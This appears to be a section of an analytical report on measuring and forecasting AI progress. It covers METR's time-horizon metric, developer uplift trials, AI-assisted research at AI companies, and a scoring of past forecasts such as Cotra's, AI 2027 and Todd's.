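Measuring how long people take with and without AI avoids most of these problems. In 2025, METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI, a figure repeated in the online summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

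Agents were already passing many benchmark tasks by then, so the result looked like strong evidence of decoupling. But a simple model shows how AI can slow people down at one level of ability and speed them up a little later. Suppose a task takes a developer a time t without AI. With AI, the developer always spends a time c on instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

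$$t_{\text{AI}} = c + (1-p)\,t,$$

so AI saves time only if p is greater than c/t. With c at 30 percent of t, the results are:

| Agent's success rate | Time with AI, relative to without | Speed, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 2.5 |

An improvement from 10 to 30 percent only brings the developer back to the starting point, while one from 70 to 90 percent raises speed by half. Usefulness can therefore lag behind scores for years and then grow faster than they do. (The model assumes that the developer notices every failure. Undetected errors would make AI less useful than the table suggests.)

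METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), found such a change. It covers December 2025 to February 2026 and states that newer models materially speed developers up. It also states that the trial's method is no longer reliable and that the true speedup was probably larger than in the raw data. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to work without it.

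This kind of selection can hide a large effect. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and does nothing for the rest, it saves a quarter of the total. But if the developer withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be zero. Many developers now also run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents may finish three tasks in the time one used to take, while the recorded time for each task stays the same.

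METR has since tried a different design, giving every participant the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked participants to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. They randomly assigned each person to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, a speedup of 1.8 times.

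Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 came out about four months apart in 2026. METR's trend since 2023 would predict roughly one doubling of the horizon in that time, so usefulness to a researcher on this task improved almost as much as the horizon should have. But the pilot involved only one task, and its result can be measured by a computer. AI has improved most on that kind of work, which gave the newer model an advantage.

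### Research inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex tasks. OpenAI added that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these gains, because research has many other bottlenecks.

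METR's review of Anthropic points to larger effects. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of Anthropic's doubled pace of progress and saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. If this is right, AI is very useful to the people who build it. But the estimate of that pace relies largely on a capability index made of benchmarks, so it can't independently show whether benchmark gains translate into other useful work.

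OpenAI's November data are less favorable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. These figures don't contradict the September announcement, which was about well-defined tasks under human direction, but they show how much those conditions matter.

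On METR's November suite, recent models have a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete 93 percent of three-hour tasks if its success curve has a slope of 1. OpenAI's agents completed about half that share. The models and tasks may differ, so this is only a rough estimate of the gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to verify.

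### Tasks that require judgment

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that have no automatic test. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's report, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

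Models have also improved at evaluation design. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. A design can evidently clear the bar without being useful to METR's staff. The ratings rank models but don't measure how far apart they are, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or tell whether judgment is improving as fast as coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

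Designing a good evaluation resembles choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. If the time people take to make such choices increasingly limits research, faster coding will add less and less to the overall pace. The gap between coding speed and research pace would grow even if AI's judgment improved steadily, because more and more of the remaining work would be what AI does worst.

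### Is the gap growing?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the 80 percent horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal data with his estimates of what METR's chart should show for the same models, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of 1 September, he estimates 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

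The internal data are some of the best evidence available, because they describe work that people wanted done. Naam compares them with a weaker figure, an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on its earlier suite unreliable, even at 50 percent success, so the conversion behind that figure extends far beyond the data that support it.

High reliability also magnifies small differences. Critics have suggested to Naam that some internal tasks may be impossible, for instance because a request lacks necessary information. Suppose a share z of requests is impossible. To succeed on 80 percent of all requests, an agent then has to succeed on

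$$\frac{0.8}{1-z}$$

of the possible ones. With a slope of 1, the 80 percent horizon is normally a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. If 10 percent of requests are impossible, it falls to an eighth, and if 19 percent are, to an eightieth. At 20 percent it is zero, however good the agent. A 33-fold gap at this level of reliability could therefore come from a fairly modest number of bad requests.

Impossible requests are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Even if a fifth of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, its agents would have completed only 58 percent of the rest, far below the 93 percent that a 40-hour horizon implies. Real work at OpenAI seems considerably harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length.

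A constant share of impossible tasks below that limit would shorten the internal horizon without changing its doubling time, so it would not explain slower growth. Agents may be improving less on real work than on tests. Researchers may also be handing over harder tasks as the agents get better, as OpenAI's September report describes, in which case the internal measure would understate progress. Measurement error could also explain the slowdown over so short a period. At the rate METR found in November, the horizon would double only about once in the four months between June and October, and Kwa notes that errors of a factor of two in each direction have been normal.

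The data show a large gap between scores and useful work, but they don't establish that the gap is growing. Its size varies too much with the kind of work for a single correction factor. The evidence for growth is a weak finding about merge rates and a comparison of four months of internal data with an estimated trend. The evidence against it is that agents improved similarly on messier tasks up to early 2025, and that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up. Unlike processors after 2004, whose single-thread speed fell clearly behind their transistor counts, agents have become more useful as their scores rose, at least for programming and for research tasks with measurable results. For work that depends on judgment, there isn't yet a trend line to compare with the scores.

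## How forecasts read off these lines have fared

A forecast can miss because progress was faster or slower than assumed, or because the final number doesn't measure the same thing as the starting number. In December 2024 Cotra predicted that the annualized revenue of the leading AI companies (one month's revenue times 12) would grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she says a friend put the starting figure at $6.4 billion. She thinks she multiplied her starting figure by a growth factor, and the same factor applied to $6.4 billion gives $24 billion. Measured in doublings, the wrong baseline then accounts for about 60 percent of the miss. She had also misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which was close to $17 billion.

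Any forecast from a trend line can be taken apart in this way. Suppose a forecaster starts from a value M₀ and assumes a doubling time T. If the true starting value was M₀*, the true doubling time was T*, and the final instrument reads s times as high as the first one, then after a time t

$$\log_2\frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}} = \log_2\frac{M_0^*}{M_0} + t\left(\frac{1}{T^*}-\frac{1}{T}\right) + \log_2 s.$$

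Only the middle term is a mistake about the speed of progress.

### Effective compute in 2020

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected when someone could afford that much compute. Her median estimate was 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

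Her forecast date can't be scored yet, but one of her inputs can. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, or about 0.4 doublings of efficiency a year. The later estimates of 3.5-fold and sixfold annual gains amount to 1.8 and 2.6 doublings. The higher estimate uses a broader definition of algorithmic progress, which may account for some of the difference between the two. Even if it accounts for the whole difference, that is only a little over a third of the gap between her assumption and the higher estimate, and the rest is an error in the rate.

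Such an error moves the forecast date a lot. Cotra also assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years and that spending on the largest training run would eventually double every two years. Her three trends together gave 1.3 doublings a year. A target 30 doublings away would take 23 years at that rate, but 11 years if algorithms contributed 1.8 doublings a year.

### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research within about two years. Its writers based their timeline partly on METR's time horizons and gave a lot of weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the previous time, then infinitely many doublings take only

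$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q}.$$

With a first doubling of six months and q = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after five years.

By August 2025 the scenario looked too fast. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's horizon at 80 percent reliability was 25 minutes, up from 20 for o3. A commenter replied that the scenario's superexponential line reached 4 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that from o3's 20 minutes in April required a doubling every 2.4 months. The 80 percent horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, after doubling about every 3.8 months, which is 63 percent of the forecast speed. The true shortfall may be slightly larger, because METR had by then switched to a new suite, TH1.1, which stretched the scale.

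Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a top SWE-bench score of 85 percent by the end of August 2025, but the actual top score was 75 percent. It was still only 81 percent the following February. Flaws in the test may partly explain the gap, since no model could legitimately have scored much above 84 percent, according to OpenAI's later audit.

The scenario's writers have since revised their dates. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. They judged that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, which would put an automated coder in 2028 instead of 2027. A later update raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. In November, Mowshowitz described METR's finding of doubled progress at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario.

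These verdicts are based on different quantities. The scenario predicted faster progress on horizons and SWE-bench than occurred, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. An overall pace averages such predictions, so it depends on which ones the scorer includes.

Other forecasters had considered even faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that the 50 percent horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5's measured horizon that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours six months later.

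### Seventeen weeks by October 2028

Ho and colleagues extended their capability scale by three years, at 0.55 units a year, to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. To make the score easier to interpret, they converted it to a time horizon H with a formula fitted to METR's TH1.0 data:

$$H = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}\ \text{minutes}.$$

The forecast is 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30. At a score of 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks of 168 hours. The published figure therefore seems to be in 168-hour weeks, with the difference between 11 and 17 due to rounding of the score. METR's horizons are measured in working time, so a reader who takes the 17 weeks for working weeks understates the forecast about fourfold.

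The forecast is on course so far. For November 2026, the same line and formula give 40 hours, which is the horizon recent models have on METR's new suite, TH2. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 17 round-the-clock weeks in about September 2028. If weeks are counted as working weeks, it would reach 17 in early 2028, and the forecast would look too slow. The match may be partly luck, because nobody has established that an hour on TH2 means the same as an hour on TH1.0.

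### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, but "probably around 40 hours" in reality. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, as measured under TH1.0. METR released TH1.1 fifteen days after her forecast.

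By 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR first put its horizon at 14.5 hours, then at 12 after fixing the error in its curve fitting. Going from 4.8 to 12 hours takes 1.3 doublings, and the switch to TH1.1 contributed only about 0.15 of them, so the change of suite explains little of the surprise. Noise could explain more, because the interval around 12 hours was wide, but Cotra also looked at the individual tasks and found that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time.

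She traced her mistake mainly to her rule of thumb of two doublings a year, since horizons had recently grown faster. She also noticed that she should have counted from Opus 4.5's release in November, not from January. The table shows how much each choice changes a forecast that starts from a 5-hour horizon.

| Assumed doubling time | Year-end horizon, counting from 1 January | Counting from 24 November |
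|---|---|---|
| 212 days (trend from 2019) | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| 6 months (her rule of thumb) | 20 hours | 23 hours |
| 118 days (trend from 2024) | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months (2025 only) | 54 hours | 68 hours |

The year is ending with a third suite in use, so whether 24 hours was too low depends on how one settles the question.

| Basis for the verdict | Longest horizon | Verdict on 24 hours |
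|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | 4.8 hours, with no newer models tested | None possible |
| TH1.1 | At least 16 hours | Undecided |
| TH2 as reported | About 40 hours | Too low |
| TH2 converted to TH1.0, if TH2 reads like TH1.1 | About 26 hours | Nearly right |
| TH2 converted to TH1.0, if TH2 stretches the scale by another factor of 1.2 | About 19 hours | Too high |

The conversions use Opus 4.5 as a fixed point, which scored 289 minutes on TH1.0 and 320 on TH1.1. Forty hours on TH1.1 is 2.9 doublings above 320 minutes. Dividing by Costa's slope of 1.206 gives 2.4 doublings on TH1.0, or 26 hours. The slope of about 1.03 that fits the stronger models gives 34 hours. None of these conversions is reliable enough to settle a bet.

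Cotra's wording fits the 40-hour figure better, because she asked about the longest horizon reported and expected METR to add tasks that would somewhat change the mix, though she wrote that she wasn't "thinking too hard about that now". Read literally, her median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the outcome fell near her 80th percentile, which is an ordinary miss. But this comparison tests her prediction of what METR would publish, and it is weaker evidence about how much AI had improved.

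Her correction may have gone too far. In March she guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite. At TH2's rate, the horizon would take almost five more months to grow from 40 hours to 100. She might still be right about the tasks she had in mind, since TH2 contains different ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50 percent horizon of years to decades by the same date, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Forecasts of "the time horizon" at the end of 2026 therefore range from a day to decades, and much of that range comes from the choice of tasks.

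Policies that depend on horizons face the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that governments reassess their plans once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. By March, agents had written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. Yet METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. An official could cite the compiler to argue that the report's condition had been met, or METR's judgment to argue that it hadn't.

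### When long tasks come apart

Cotra doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning beyond a few weeks of work. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people reading a page or so each could do it in a minute. METR excludes tasks that split so easily. Debugging a single fault can't be divided among people, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long project usually divides into parts, and a project of several years nearly always does.

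If very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Its horizon in hours of solo human work would rise sharply with little further gain in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. For the tasks METR has used so far, team time and solo time are similar, but for longer ones they could diverge quickly. A superexponential forecast might then be right if difficulty is measured in solo hours but wrong if it is measured in team hours.

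### Todd's scores

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, some of them for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

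| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Todd | 6 hours | On course in October |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
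| Revenue of frontier AI companies | Todd | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

Drift explains part of the error in the horizon forecast. The 80 percent horizon rose from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 to 3 hours in eight months. The usual forecast allowed sixteen months for those 2.8 doublings, so the measured horizon grew twice as fast as expected. If TH1.1 lengthened 80 percent horizons by Costa's factor of 1.2, it accounts for about a quarter of the error, measured in logarithms, and faster progress accounts for the rest.

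Todd blames his FrontierMath miss on how he read the scale. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large as one from 10 to 20 percent. In logits, those gains are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent is only 0.20. Part of his miss therefore came from the uneven percentage scale rather than a change in the test.

Using logits would not have been enough, because the forecast also depends on where the trend starts. The top FrontierMath score jumped from about 2 percent to 24 percent in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, and stood at 40 percent a year later. Extending that year's trend in logits to September 2026 gives 90 percent if the trend starts at 2 percent, but 54 percent if it starts a few days later at 24 percent. The name "FrontierMath" can also be ambiguous, because Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in 2025. Cotra's January forecast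 of about 80 percent specified the original three tiers.

Todd's other explanation is that he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

The best evidence that people underestimated the rate of AI progress comes from outcomes that a change of test could not have affected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium problems. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. AI revenue also beat most forecasts.

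Still, the direction of the error depends on the period. Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. The misses Todd counted are also related, because a single burst of progress in mathematics and coding would make many forecasts too low at once. They show that people underestimated this burst, but they don't establish that people always underestimate AI.

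### The case for extending the line anyway

Simple extrapolation has done well against expert opinion. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) recalls that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had said a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with those forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its test, ForecastBench, and by August agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament. Drift is less of a worry for forecasting tests than for most benchmarks, because questions about future events have no answers to leak into training data.

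Cotra draws a similar lesson from her own inaccurate forecast. She thinks she would have done better by extending the previous year's growth. That rule also leaves little room for the forecaster's preferences. But Intel also extended simple lines to forecast clock speeds of 10 and 30 gigahertz, and anyone who applied the rule to clock speed in 2004 would have been wrong. Slower growth in the supply of compute could likewise slow the horizon trend.

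Forecasters can guard against such failures by comparing several lines. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect signals instead of trusting one metric, and they find it reassuring that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates. They also warn that all these methods share limitations and that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration.

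How much several lines add depends on whether their errors are independent. If n lines are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as good as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent lines. Four lines with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.3.

Many AI trend lines share data. Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to fit their conversion formula, so any agreement between their forecast in hours and METR's trend comes partly from the shared data. *AI 2027* also relied on METR's horizons. Cotra derived her FrontierMath forecast from her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes FrontierMath, so if both turn out right, they should count as little more than one success. Experts and traders can also read METR's chart before they answer a survey or place a bet.

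Revenue, open mathematical problems and forecasting tournaments are better checks, because none of them uses METR's tasks. All three moved faster than many informed people expected. They are evidence that progress has been fast, but no one has a formula for converting them into a time horizon, so they can't show whether the horizon at the end of 2026 is 19, 26 or 40 hours.
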